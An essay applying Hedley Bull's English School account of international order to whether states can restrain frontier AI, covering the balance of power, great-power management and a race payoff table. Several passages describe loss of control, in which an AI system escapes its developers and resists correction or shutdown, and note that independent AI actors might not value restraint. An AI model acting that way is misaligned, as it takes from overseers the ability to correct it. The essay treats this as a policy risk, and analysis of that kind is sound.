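# Can the Institutions of International Society Restrain Frontier AI? The English School's Account of Order Without a World Government

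## How states keep order without a world government

The English School is an approach to international relations that focuses on how states live together with no government above them. It took shape in the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, a group of scholars and diplomats that began work in the late 1950s. Hedley Bull (1932–85), an Australian scholar who had run the British Foreign Office's arms control unit, gave the best-known account in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull used "anarchy" to mean only the absence of a common ruler. He argued that states in that condition still keep a degree of order through five institutions: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, management by the great powers, and war kept within limits. Scholars have barely begun to study whether these institutions, or others that Bull's successors have proposed, could restrain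 frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

One reason to doubt that the institutions of international society could restrain frontier AI goes back to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century author of *Leviathan*. Suppose that several states and companies can build an AI system capable of catastrophic harm. They might all be safer if they all went slowly, but none can be sure that the others will, and any that slows down alone falls behind. Promises to go slowly give little assurance when nobody can enforce them. The Leviathan argument concludes that the dangerous work will stop only when one authority is strong enough to control everyone who could do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed a version of this argument for dangerous technologies in general.

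In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Bull (1981) answered the general form of this argument, the case for world government. He wrote that its advocates accept Hobbes's picture of rulers who watch one another in the "posture of gladiators", but add that states should do what Hobbes's individuals do and submit to a common power. Hobbes did not take that step, and the only universal kingdom he wrote of was the Kingdom of God. The step also runs into an old difficulty with his social contract, because if parties without a ruler cannot keep agreements, it is hard to see how they could make and keep the agreement that sets up the ruler. Immanuel Kant avoided this difficulty by expecting states to become republics, which could cooperate as earlier states could not.

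Bull's main objection, following the tradition of the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, was that states already form a rough society. They trade, send envoys, and accept rules about when and how to fight. They do this partly out of prudence, but also because they have a stake in keeping the arrangement going. Justice in such a society is uncertain, and nobody administers the rules well. But if Bull was right that it is still a society, the lack of a world government does not by itself show that restraint is impossible.

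Specialists on Hobbes would say the argument is only loosely his. Monthathip (2025) complains in *International anarchy?* that scholars of international relations read modern ideas of anarchy back into him, and Lechner thinks in *What Hobbes really thought about war* that they exaggerate the likeness between states and individuals. The name "Leviathan argument" is best taken as a label for a modern argument.

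### Order and its goals

Bull used "order" to mean a pattern of activity that sustains certain elementary goals. He thought any society has three such goals: some security against violence, some assurance that people will keep their promises, and some stability in who possesses what. A society can have order in this sense and still be unjust or see a good deal of fighting.

The society of states has goals of its own as well, and Bull put them in this order:

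1. the survival of the system and society of states itself, for example against a power that tries to turn it into an empire;
2. the independence of individual states;
3. peace, in the sense that war among members is the exception;
4. the goals of all social life, which are limits on violence, kept promises and stable possession.

Bull ranked peace third because he was describing what states have done. They have repeatedly gone to war to stop one state from dominating the rest, and he counted such wars as a defence of order. Great powers have also absorbed small states and justified it by the need for a balance of power, as Prussia, Austria and Russia did with Poland in the eighteenth century, so even independence ranks below the survival of the society of states. By the same ranking, a lead in AI that let one state dictate to the others would threaten the two highest goals even without a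 war, and states that used force to prevent it could claim to be upholding order.

Bull distinguishes an international system from an international society. States form a system once they have enough contact that each must take the others' actions into account. They form a society when they also regard common rules as binding on them and share in working common institutions. Two rival governments that track each other's AI laboratories are in a system, but whether they are also in a society with respect to AI depends on whether they accept any rule about it.

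### The five institutions

By an institution, Bull meant the settled "habits and practices" by which states pursue common goals, rather than an organisation with a building and a staff. *The primary institutions of international society* (Buzan, 2004) distinguishes primary from secondary institutions. Primary institutions, such as diplomacy, are durable practices that evolved more than they were designed, and they shape what states are and what they may properly do. Buzan borrows a comparison with a game, in which primary institutions determine both what the pieces are and how the players move them. Secondary institutions are those that states deliberately design, such as treaties, international organisations and summit series, including yearly summits on AI safety.

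The distinction matters because new summits and panels do not by themselves show that states are restraining AI. Researchers have not settled how closely changes in the designed bodies go with changes in the deeper practices, and *The political international society* (2014) tries to develop a theory of this relationship.

Bull's five are all primary.

A balance of power exists when no state can dictate to the others. Its function is to keep the system from becoming an empire, and it gives the independence of weaker states some protection.

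International law sets out the basic rules of coexistence, so governments know what they owe one another and what they can complain about. No police force enforces these rules. Governments mostly comply because they expect something in return or because they value the rules.

Diplomacy is the conduct of relations by official agents and by peaceful means. According to Kerr (2018), in *Bull, Hedley (1932–85)*, Bull thought its functions were to carry messages, negotiate agreements, gather information about other countries and reduce friction. Bull also thought it had a symbolic function, because the presence of diplomats is visible evidence that an international society exists.

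Great-power management is the practice in which the strongest states claim special rights and duties in keeping order, and other states accept that claim. Its purpose is to control quarrels among the great powers and give some direction to the rest of the world's affairs.

War differs from the other four institutions because, without limits, it would destroy the order they maintain. Bull included it because states have also used force to uphold international law and preserve the balance of power. For force to serve these purposes, states have had to limit who may use it, for what causes, by what means and how far the fighting spreads.

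This list is not settled. Buzan points out that Bull gave no criteria for what belongs on it and did not explain why it differs from the list of his older colleague Martin Wight, which included alliances, guarantees and neutrality. When Buzan compared the lists of six writers, diplomacy and international law appeared on all six, war on four, the balance of power on three, and great-power management only on Bull's. Sovereignty was on every list except Bull's, because he had filed it under a different heading. This is relevant to AI because great-power management is what people most often have in mind when they call for Washington and Beijing to settle the issue between them, and it has the least support among Bull's colleagues.

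The lists also change over time. Kalevi Holsti, one of the six, argued that colonialism was no longer an institution, that trade had become one and that war had decayed. Buzan thinks Bull's five describe an older international society in which states expected little of one another beyond coexistence. *Returning to Hedley Bull* instead proposes defining primary institutions by necessity, as the minimum that international order requires, which is closer to Bull's own approach. Buzan's reading allows that a new institution could develop around a new danger. Under the necessity definition, its supporters would also have to show that order requires it or something that performs the same function.

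Another criticism goes deeper than Bull's choice of institutions. Iver Neumann, whom Kerr cites, objected that Bull treated diplomacy and the other institutions as reflections of international society, not as what makes it. This distinction affects how one reads the evidence on AI diplomacy. If diplomacy only reflects international society, a flurry of talks on AI shows that common interests already exist, and one should not expect the talks to produce any. If diplomacy helps to constitute that society, talks between rivals could create new common interests.

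### Why states can live without a ruler, and Bull's doubt

Hobbes thought life without government was unbearable for individuals. Bull gave three reasons why it is easier for states to bear.

Hobbes argued that rulers who threaten each other across frontiers also protect work and social life at home, so the lack of a world government does not cause the misery that individuals would suffer without a state.

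States are also harder to destroy than individual people. Spinoza observed that a man has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a commonwealth can keep up its defence without depending on any one member. Bull added two points from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. War never consists of one instantaneous blow, so states have time to reconsider, and its results are never absolute, so a defeated state may recover.

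The remaining reason is that states have never been equally vulnerable. In Hobbes's state of nature, everyone fears everyone because even the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest. Among states, great powers are safer than small ones, and islands have at times been safer than their continental neighbours. Between the world wars, people described Canada as a "fireproof house", while Belgium was on the front line. Bull regarded this inequality as a basic condition of the order that states had built.

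Bull then questioned his own argument. A nuclear war might be the single, instantaneous blow that Clausewitz had ruled out. Its result might be absolute, since it could destroy a whole people along with their state, leaving no hope of recovery. If nuclear weapons kept spreading, they might also put all states in the position of Hobbes's individuals, among whom the weakest can kill the strongest. Bull asked whether anarchy was still more tolerable for states than for individuals.

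He answered cautiously that the nuclear era was still at its beginning and that the world was not yet "a unit veto system", in which each state can destroy every other at once. It might never become one. The spread of nuclear weapons up to 1981 had not removed the inequalities between states. Nor had the weapons driven governments towards a contract of world government, whether or not they should have. Many people saw the new vulnerability as a guarantee of peace, which made anarchy more tolerable than before. Fear of death had kept the nuclear powers armed and on guard against each other, but it had also pushed the two superpowers to practise restraint and to improvise rules on arms control, crisis management and spheres of influence, where existing law was of little help.

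As Bull concedes, the fact that governments did not set up a world authority does not show that this was wise. The argument from deterrence is stronger because it describes a mechanism. Each superpower knew what the other's weapons would do to it, knew who would have fired them, and had its own cities to lose. Even so, Bull called the hopes that rested on deterrence precarious.

### Three dangers from frontier AI

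Frontier AI raises Bull's question again. The answer depends on which danger one has in mind, because different dangers undermine different reasons he gave for tolerating anarchy. The discussion below applies his argument to AI, a case he did not consider.

Misuse is the danger that a state or group deliberately uses an AI system to do great harm, such as by designing a pathogen or attacking the networks a country runs on. It comes closest to Hobbes's case of the weak man who can kill the strong one. If a capable system put mass killing within the reach of a small group, size and distance would protect the great powers much less than they have until now. Deterrence would help against a state that others could identify and punish, but it would help little against a group with no territory or an attacker nobody can trace.

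Loss of human control is the danger that an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend, and that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Deterrence does not apply to this danger, because no government has decided to attack. The Leviathan argument is also weaker, because it assumes that a state gains by racing ahead, and a state that builds a system it cannot control gains nothing. A government that believed in this danger would have a reason to hold back even if no one could compel it to. But governments may not believe in it, or each may think its own engineers can prevent it. Bull noted that mankind has never had an external enemy to unite it politically. An AI system beyond anyone's control would be about as close to such an enemy as states are likely to face, though they might not all agree on that until it was too late to help.

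A state would have a decisive advantage in AI if it got so far ahead that other states could no longer resist it. The usual fear is that a lead in AI would compound, because it would help the leading state get further ahead. Bull feared that nuclear weapons might make states equally vulnerable, whereas a decisive lead in AI would make one state nearly safe and leave the rest exposed. Some inequality between states had helped make anarchy bearable, but inequality on this scale would end both anarchy and the independence of the other states.

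As Bull read him, Hobbes gives us no good reason to resist a world government established by conquest. People whose own ruler can no longer protect them may submit to the conqueror, and his theory leaves out the usual grounds on which statesmen have justified resistance, such as the need to preserve a balance of power. Anyone who makes the Leviathan argument that only a single authority can make AI safe therefore has to explain why that authority should not simply be whichever state wins the race. There may be good answers, but they have to come from outside Hobbes's theory.

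### What English School writers have said about AI

Very little existing work takes up these questions. The closest is a chapter by Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*. They use the distinction between system and society to argue that anarchy is not universal but weaker within groups of states that share interests and some sense of identity. From this they expect "AI communities" to form. They see the United States seeking exclusive cooperation among its allies, China and Russia building their own AI realms, sometimes together, and many states in between, much like the non-aligned countries of the Cold War. They think fear has outweighed ideals even in democracies, some of which have banned apps and devices because they came from China. They foresee a world split along "identitarian" lines. Their argument is about which states will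 work together and bears on restraint only indirectly, since rival AI communities would presumably find it harder to agree on limits for everyone.

Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in International Society*, use Wight's three traditions of thought about world politics instead of Bull's five institutions. In their realist reading, AI adds to the power of states that are already strong. In their rationalist reading, which follows Grotius, AI is a collective action problem that requires shared rules. Here they contrast the OECD's voluntary principles with the European Union's binding AI Act. They take the demand for universal ethical standards from the revolutionist tradition, which descends from Kant. They conclude that compliance is uneven and enforcement weak. Their study reviews documents published between 2019 and 2024, so it is better evidence of how people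 have framed the issue than of what has restrained any developer.

Iskandar and colleagues remark that few studies connect AI to the core theories of international relations, and Kaya Yetiş, reviewing Ndzendze and Marwala's book in 2024, also thought the discipline had not fully engaged with AI. Most of what one can say about Bull's institutions and frontier AI is therefore inference from what he and his successors wrote about other subjects.

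### A test of restraint

An institution restrains frontier AI if it changes what developers build or when they build it, and developers bypass it if their work goes on unaffected. One can tell which is happening by asking three questions about each institution.

A restraint on AI can affect the building of a system, its release, or only its use. A ceiling on the computing power used in training governs building. A rule that outside experts must examine a model before its public release governs release, and a ban on letting AI fire weapons governs use. Limits on release and use can do a lot against misuse by outsiders, but they do much less about two other dangers. People could lose control of a system while it is still inside the laboratory, and a state could gain a decisive advantage from a system it never releases.

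International institutions may be too slow for frontier AI. Negotiators can spend ten years on a treaty, while developers replace their best systems within months. An institution that worked well for naval guns or nuclear missiles may have done so because those weapons changed slowly enough for governments to notice and respond. How much time governments would have with AI depends largely on whether being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

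Bull's institutions work on states, but the builders of frontier AI are mostly companies. An agreement between governments binds a company only if the company's own government can and will enforce it. Most governments have no such company, and well over a hundred of these could sign a treaty without it covering a single frontier developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* argues that middle powers do not control whether or how AI gets built, and that the race still open to them is to adapt it to their own governments and economies.

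## The case for restraint through a balance of power

A country with no frontier AI developer has reason to worry that countries with one could dictate to it. Of Bull's five institutions, the balance of power is the most directly relevant to that worry. It also requires little trust, since each state mainly has to protect its own independence.

In *The Balance of Power and International Order*, the fifth chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull (1977) took his definition of the balance of power from Emmerich de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist. Under that definition, no state can "prédominer absolument", or predominate absolutely. Because only absolute predominance is ruled out, one state can have the best AI systems in the world without upsetting the balance, so long as the others keep enough means to refuse its demands.

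Bull also saw the balance as a practice, not only a distribution of power. Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, highlights Bull's remark that it implies "self-restraint as well as the restraint of others". States have to stop a rival from becoming dominant and also give up that ambition themselves.

### Kinds of balance

Bull distinguished simple balances, between two great powers, from complex ones among three or more. A simple balance requires the two powers to be roughly equal, but in a complex one even "gross inequalities" need not let the strongest dictate, because the others can combine against it. Frontier AI looks closer to the simple kind. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the race as currently a contest between the United States and China, although private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. If only two states count,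 no third party can make up the difference when one falls behind.

A general balance covers all the great powers, while a local balance covers one region. Bull accepted that a great power could dominate its own neighbourhood while the general balance held. A balance between the United States and China would therefore give little protection to a small country that depended on one of them for its AI.

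Bull also compared international politics to a game played on "many chessboards". During the Cold War the Soviet Union was a leading player in nuclear deterrence, but Japan took its place in trade and investment. Bull thought the boards were connected, so that a state could use its strength on one to help it on another. A state that lags in AI might offset its weakness with nuclear weapons or control of a vital supply. People who fear a decisive AI lead worry that it would let the leading state win on every board at once.

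A balance of power can be objective, meaning that power is actually balanced, or subjective, meaning that governments believe it is. Bull thought a lasting balance had to be both, and that a mismatch would leave it "fragile and impermanent". A mismatch is likely with AI because, as Segal notes, it is mainly people inside the laboratories who know what the models can and cannot do. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* describes some historians' argument that this kind of uncertainty, together with a bloc mentality, set off the First World War when a minor event tested the perceived balance.

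Finally, a balance may be fortuitous or contrived. A fortuitous balance is an accident, such as a deadlock between two states that are both trying to win. In a contrived balance, at least one state makes equilibrium its policy, whether by stopping a single rival from gaining military preponderance or by joining a grand alliance against a state seeking dominance. If American and Chinese developers are close only because both are racing, their balance is fortuitous. It would end as soon as one of them won, and neither would be holding back to preserve it.

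### Why the other institutions depend on it

General balances of power keep the system from becoming an empire, and local ones protect weaker states. According to *632/5 The Anarchical Society*, Saass22 Wiki's reading notes on Bull's book, Bull also argued that both have provided the conditions in which diplomacy, law, war and great-power management could operate.

Bull accepted war as a last resort for keeping the balance of power because he ranked the survival of the society of states above peace. He also thought that international law depended on the balance, but that states often had to break the law to preserve the balance. A pre-emptive strike on a rising power is the obvious example, and sabotaging a rival's AI programme would raise the same difficulty.

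In Little's account, the other four institutions depend on the balance of power. International law rests on reciprocity, and a state that dominates the others has no need to reciprocate. A balance helps diplomacy because it makes even a small state a possible ally, so strong states have a reason to deal with it. Great-power management needs more than one great power, and the first duty of such powers is to maintain the general balance. War can uphold rules or stop a conqueror only if some other state is able to fight back. On this reading, a state that came to dominate the rest through AI would destroy the other four institutions along with the balance.

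But Little also finds that the support is mutual. European governments could not have calculated a balance without the reports of resident diplomats. He therefore separates two dynamics that Bull ran together. In an adversarial balance, states watch one another, arm and form alliances to protect their own positions. In an associational balance, they treat the balance as a common goal and restrain themselves. Bull's chapter is mostly about the adversarial dynamic, and he discusses the associational one mainly when he turns to the great powers. The distinction matters for AI because matching a rival model for model is adversarial balancing, which slows nobody down. An associational understanding that neither side will try for dominance could slow both.

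### Nuclear deterrence as a separate institution

Bull thought nuclear deterrence was a different institution from the balance of power, so on his account the long nuclear peace does not show what a balance can do about a dangerous technology. He gave four reasons for the distinction. Deterrence concerns one kind of weapon, while the balance concerns overall power. It does not need parity, because each side only has to be able to destroy the other, even if one has many more weapons. It rests on the belief that the other side would retaliate, while a balance rests mainly on the power states actually have. And its only purpose is to keep the peace, whereas states may go to war to keep a balance. Bull also thought that deterrence did nothing to prevent an accidental nuclear war or to limit one that had started, and that it relied heavily on leaders acting rationally.

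A state whose missiles could survive a first strike and destroy the attacker has, in principle, enough of them and can stop building. It is hard to say how much AI would be enough. If a state is safe only while it maintains parity with its rival, it can stop developing AI only when its rival stops.

Nuclear weapons might give states that fall behind in AI the basic security they otherwise lack, since a state that could still destroy the AI leader would not be at its mercy. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison ask whether AI could erode nuclear deterrents. If it did, a lagging state would lose that protection and have a much stronger reason to race.

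### The argument for several AI powers

OpenAI, one of the leading developers, makes the case in terms close to Vattel's. Its *Introducing AI Futures* says the American Founders wanted to prevent too much concentration of power, but not all concentration, by "checking power against power, and ambition against ambition". For advanced machine intelligence, it likewise stops short of radical decentralisation and recommends a balance in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". OpenAI has an obvious interest in a world with room for several large developers. Taken literally, though, "small set of actors" would also rule out a world run by three or four laboratories, including OpenAI.

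In a broader argument about states, corporations and civil society, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, regards protection against concentrated power as a key to safe technological progress, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. His remedy, which MEXC quotes, is to "mandate more diffusion". He points to Lido, a service that holds about 24% of the ether staked to secure the network. People fear it less than they would a single company of that size, he says, because several dozen operators run it. By analogy, a leading AI developer with genuinely divided control might alarm its rivals less than one that answers to a single person.

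When only one state or company has a very capable AI system, everyone else depends on its intentions and competence, and on nobody stealing or seizing the system. When several have one, any that tried to dominate would face others able to resist, which gives each a reason not to try. Little calls balance-of-power theory a self-fulfilling prophecy in this sense, but notes that Napoleon and Hitler tried anyway and that overwhelming coalitions then defeated them. Several developers can also defend against one another's failures. The case for a balance is an answer to the Leviathan argument too, because a single authority over AI would have nobody to check it.

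The case for a balance of power also has weaknesses. The Founders' checks operated inside a state with courts and a common government, which international society lacks. The coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler needed years to win, and a compounding lead in AI might not leave rivals that long. A balance among governments would not deter misuse by small groups. It would also do little to prevent loss of control, since every additional developer is another place from which a dangerous system could escape.

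Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and two technology executives raise a further difficulty in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024). They expect some stability to survive while the main actors are human, even if AI advises them. If AI systems became "practically independent" political and military actors, they write, an "uncharted disequilibrium" would replace the balance. They trace the old equilibrium partly to the "inherent equality of the players", which is hard to reconcile with Bull's view that inequality among states made anarchy bearable. Their remarks on restraint are a more serious problem for his theory. The pain of war and a sense of their own weakness have held human belligerents back, and a machine may feel neither. Bull's contrived balance needs parties that see some value in preserving the society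 they belong to, and an independent AI system might see none, even if it were a formidable counterweight.

### Why balancing can speed up a race

The main objection is that a balance of power checks domination but does not restrain the technology itself. Burns observed in *From Balance to Deterrence* in the 1950s that a new weapon may tilt the balance towards the nations best able to produce or use it. The usual way to restore the balance is to acquire the weapon too. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) reports the same concern about military AI, which seems likely to set off arms races as both democracies and autocracies try to replace soldiers with autonomous systems.

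A government that wants only to keep the balance and one that wants to dominate will both buy chips, recruit engineers and train larger models, so a rival cannot easily tell which it is facing. Kissinger and colleagues think that whoever first obtained superintelligent AI might want above all to deny it to everyone else, and would assume that its rival wanted the same. Measuring each other's progress would not reassure them, because a larger model is not always a better one, strength in one area may be a poor guide to strength in another, and a sudden breakthrough could reverse the order. Developers may also stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out that the Americans were building an atomic bomb because papers on fission had stopped appearing. Kissinger and colleagues predict that leaders in this position will assume the worst and put speed and secrecy ahead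 of safety. Balancing would then lead developers to build their systems sooner.

Defenders of the balance can reply that near-equals have the strongest reason to agree on limits. A clear leader would give up an advantage, and a clear laggard would lose its chance to catch up. Equals can accept the same ceiling while giving up about as much as each other, and neither is left vulnerable to the other. Eric Schmidt, one of Kissinger's co-authors, and the political scientist Graham Allison made a related argument at a Harvard event in November 2024, where, Russia Matters reports, they called for cooperative frameworks on AI inspired by the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the superpowers could limit their missiles and still keep enough to deter each other.

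### Two equal states

A simple model shows how parity can lead to a race or to restraint. Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each state that races adds a risk of catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by *c*. A state that races alone also gains *g* from its lead, and the other state loses *d*. The payoffs are therefore 0 for each state if both hold back, *g* − *c* for a lone racer, −*d* − *c* for the state left behind, and −2*c* for each state if both race.

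So when a rival holds back, racing is the better choice only if *g* is greater than *c*, and when a rival races, only if *d* is greater than *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 4 and *d* is 6, with *d* larger because losing one's independence is probably worse than dominating others is good.

| Danger from each racer (*c*) | Both hold back | Racing alone | Left behind | Both race | Result |
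|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −8 | −4 | Both race |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −11 | −10 | Both hold back, or both race |
| 8 | 0 | −4 | −14 | −16 | Both hold back |

When *c* is 2, each state fears its rival more than the technology. Each races regardless of what the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. When *c* is 8, each state fears the technology more than its rival and holds back even if the other does not.

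The middle row is the case where assurance matters. Each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race otherwise. Jervis explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that such states can fail to reach a shared goal because, although both gain if both cooperate, a state that cooperates alone may face disaster. An agreement that let each government check on the other could move them from −10 to 0.

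Parity can also change the numbers. If each state could detect a breach and catch up within weeks, racing alone would bring only a brief lead. If *g* then fell to 1 and *d* to 1.5, both states would hold back even with *c* at 2. This is the best version of the reply, and it depends on how quickly a rival could catch up.

It also depends on the two governments judging the danger similarly. With *g* and *d* back at 4 and 6, suppose one government puts *c* at 5 and the other at 2. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one expects this and races as well, because racing gives it −10 and holding back gives it −11.

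## The case for joint management by the great powers

Great-power management offers two equally strong states a way out of a race that leaves both worse off. They could discuss their fears, agree on limits, and use their combined power to make other countries respect those limits.

In *A Sociedade Anárquica*, the Brazilian edition of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull defines "great power" more strictly than most people do. There must be at least two great powers of comparable standing, they must be in the front rank of military strength, and both their own leaders and other states must accept that they have special rights and duties. By this definition the Roman Empire was not a great power, because it had no equals. Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany were not great powers either, because they had the military strength but were not recognized as having those rights and duties. In 1977 Bull counted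 three great powers: the United States, the Soviet Union and, less certainly, China.

A state could not become a great power through AI alone. In 1970 the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, predicted that Japan would become the first great power without the usual military means, but Bull saw no reason to believe it. The United States and China clearly have the military strength today. It is less clear whether other states would grant them special rights over AI.

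### What great powers do for order

Bull thought that inequality between states makes order easier to keep. He could not see how equally strong states would settle their disputes, since none would have to give way. Because a few states matter far more than the rest, they can simplify world politics by managing their relations with one another and by using their preponderance over the others. He described three ways of doing each. The application to AI in the last column below is not Bull's.

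| Function | Cold War example | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the general balance | Each superpower kept a deterrent | Neither seeks a lead that would leave the other helpless |
| Control crises | Both pressed their Middle Eastern allies to hold back in 1967 | Each warns the other at once if a system escapes control |
| Limit war | Arms control and measures against accidental war | Both keep AI systems from starting or widening a war |
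| Use local preponderance | Soviet control of Eastern Europe, American control of the Caribbean | Each makes its allies and customers follow its safety rules |
| Agree on spheres of influence | Neither sent troops into the other's alliance | Each answers for the developers in its own sphere |
| Act in concert | Cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons | Both impose one ceiling on training, on themselves and on others |

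A shared ceiling on training would directly change what developers build, and strict supervision of each country's own laboratories could too. An emergency line would not change development. Bull warned that great powers only sometimes play these roles. They often stir up crises and try to upset the balance instead.

Much of this management rested on unwritten rules. The superpowers acted as if they had agreed to stay out of each other's alliances and, after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, to stop illegal flights over each other's territory. Bull admitted that the only evidence for such rules was the two governments' behaviour. It was also hard to tell a breach of a rule from an attempt to change it. Unwritten rules would be even less reliable for AI, because a training run inside a data centre is much easier to hide than the Soviet tanks that Washington could see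 entering Budapest.

Spheres of influence may be the most adaptable of the six. Bull distinguished negative agreements, in which each power keeps out of the other's area, from positive ones, in which each takes on part of a common task. The Allies made a positive agreement when they divided defeated Germany into zones and each undertook to carry out a common policy in its own zone. In an AI version, Washington would police American developers and Beijing would police Chinese ones, to a standard both had accepted. Each government already has legal authority over its own companies, so neither would need new powers over the other's.

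Alexander Astrov, writing for E-International Relations, complains that Bull left "management" undefined. Nobody doubts that war or diplomacy exists, but it is unclear what great-power management refers to in practice. Astrov argues that great powers seem only to be keeping the balance of power when they manage one another, and only to be getting their way when they manage weaker states.

*Contemporary Great Power Relations* offers a working definition of management that partly answers him. A few powerful states play an outsized part in keeping order by avoiding war among themselves, settling other countries' crises before they escalate, and leading on collective problems that threaten international society. The last task is hard to reduce to balancing, since a state can balance its rivals while ignoring a pandemic. With AI, two governments would be managing, and not merely balancing, if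 both kept to a limit that either could gain by breaking.

Astrov also takes an older idea of management from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. From the seventeenth century, European governments cared about "police", the orderly administration of a state's own forces. They cared about it in other countries as well as at home, because a badly run neighbour could upset the balance of power. A government that fears losing control of AI has a similar reason to care how a rival runs its laboratories.

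### The Concert of Europe and the nuclear bargain

Great powers were using the word "management" long before Bull. Astrov traces it to Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, at the Congress of Vienna of 1814–15, where the victors over Napoleon redrew the map of Europe. Castlereagh advised the victors to consult the smaller states early and politely, so that the victors could keep "the power by concert and management" in their own hands "without openly assuming authority".

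Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia admitted defeated France to their group in 1818, and the five handled many disputes together afterwards. In London in 1830–31 they agreed that Belgium should be independent and neutral, and avoided a war among themselves over it. No great power fought another between 1815 and 1854, when Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea, and no war involved all of them until 1914. *Coral Bell and the Concert of Power* quotes Martin Wight's judgement that the Concert maintained perhaps the highest standards of "good faith, mutual consideration and restraint" in international history. Other countries suffered for some of this harmony. Austria crushed a constitutional government in Naples in 1821, and France did the same in Spain two years later.

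The Concert also suggests that the powers can begin joint management before membership is settled. In *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society*, Zala traces how they built up their managing role while it was unclear who counted as a great power. This precedent is somewhat encouraging for managing AI, where a state may lead in models, chips or energy without leading in all three.

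The nuclear precedent is closer to the problem of AI. In October 1962 Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers near to war. In Bull's reading, they then behaved as if a rule barred each from placing offensive missiles in countries next to the other. They also found a common interest in stopping other states from getting the bomb, and became the main sponsors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty is openly unequal. It let the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, while every other member promised never to acquire any. In return, the other members got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

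In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Apart from the original five nuclear powers, only India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. American security guarantees also gave several countries less reason to want a bomb, but those guarantees were themselves part of how a great power managed its allies.

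Joint management was better at stopping new states from getting nuclear weapons than at restraining the superpowers themselves. They capped some of their missiles and missile defences in 1972, yet the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the treaty for AI, because the people most worried about losing control of AI fear the most advanced systems, which the leading states are building. A treaty that stopped everyone except those states might reduce misuse without making a loss of control any less likely.

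Bull did not think that the United States and the Soviet Union had formed a true concert. They held no regular negotiations to define common aims, had no joint strategy, and, unlike the powers of 1815, announced no theory of world order.

### From rival armies to shared dangers

Cui and Buzan (2016), in *Great power management in international society*, trace great-power management from the eighteenth century and find that its functions have shifted from traditional to non-traditional security. Traditional security is mainly about protecting states from one another's armed forces. Non-traditional security covers dangers such as epidemics and climate change, which can hurt everyone without an attack. The basis for the great powers' legitimacy shifts too, since powers that win acceptance by keeping the peace among themselves may need to do something else to win it during an epidemic.

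Cui and Buzan look to both the material structure of international society and its ideas for the conditions that help or hinder great power management. On the material side, joint management of AI is helped by the fact that very few states lead and they could all suffer from a system that nobody controls. It is hindered by the fact that the same systems may help to win wars. On the side of ideas, it would help if Washington and Beijing described the danger in similar terms and accepted each other's standing. Ideological hostility would make even a sensible proposal look like a trick.

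The response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa is an example of non-traditional management. *Securitization and the Merger of Great Power Management and Global Governance* treats it as a case in which the great powers' role merged with the wider work of international bodies. The United States sent troops to Liberia to build treatment centres, and China sent medical teams to Sierra Leone. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, wants the two governments to approach AI in a similar way.

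The comparison with Ebola works well for an AI system that has escaped control, since neither country would gain from it. It works badly for a decisive lead in AI, because both countries want better AI, whereas no one was competing to develop a more potent Ebola virus. A defence ministry may see a rival's next weapon in a training run that safety researchers regard as a common hazard.

### Why two governments might be enough

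The best argument for a US–Chinese condominium, meaning joint control by the two states, is that only two parties would have to agree. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and in each pair both sides have to believe that the other is keeping its word. Two states make one pair, ten make 45, and 190 make 17,955. With a general treaty, states wouldn't have to negotiate each pair separately, but they would still have to trust each other. If two states are far enough ahead, their agreement could cover most of the dangerous work while a general treaty was still being drafted.

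The United States and China control much of what frontier AI depends on. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own. Emmie Hine, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, reports that the American company Nvidia has 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. China mines roughly 70% of the world's rare earth minerals and processes 90% of them. Each country can therefore hurt the other's AI industry by withholding supplies if the other cheats on an agreement.

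The United States and China have already bargained over the inputs to AI. In 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China as part of a trade deal in which Beijing eased its limits on rare earth exports. The deal is an odd precedent for restraint, since each side gave the other more of what it needed to build AI, but it shows that the two can make deals over these inputs when they want to.

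The United States and China could also enforce a limit on others by acting together. A developer in a third country that ignored the common limit would struggle if both countries denied it access to chips and computing services. A condominium would answer the Leviathan argument as well, because it would set a limit for everyone without putting either country under the other. But the rest of the world might see little difference between joint rule by two powers and rule by one.

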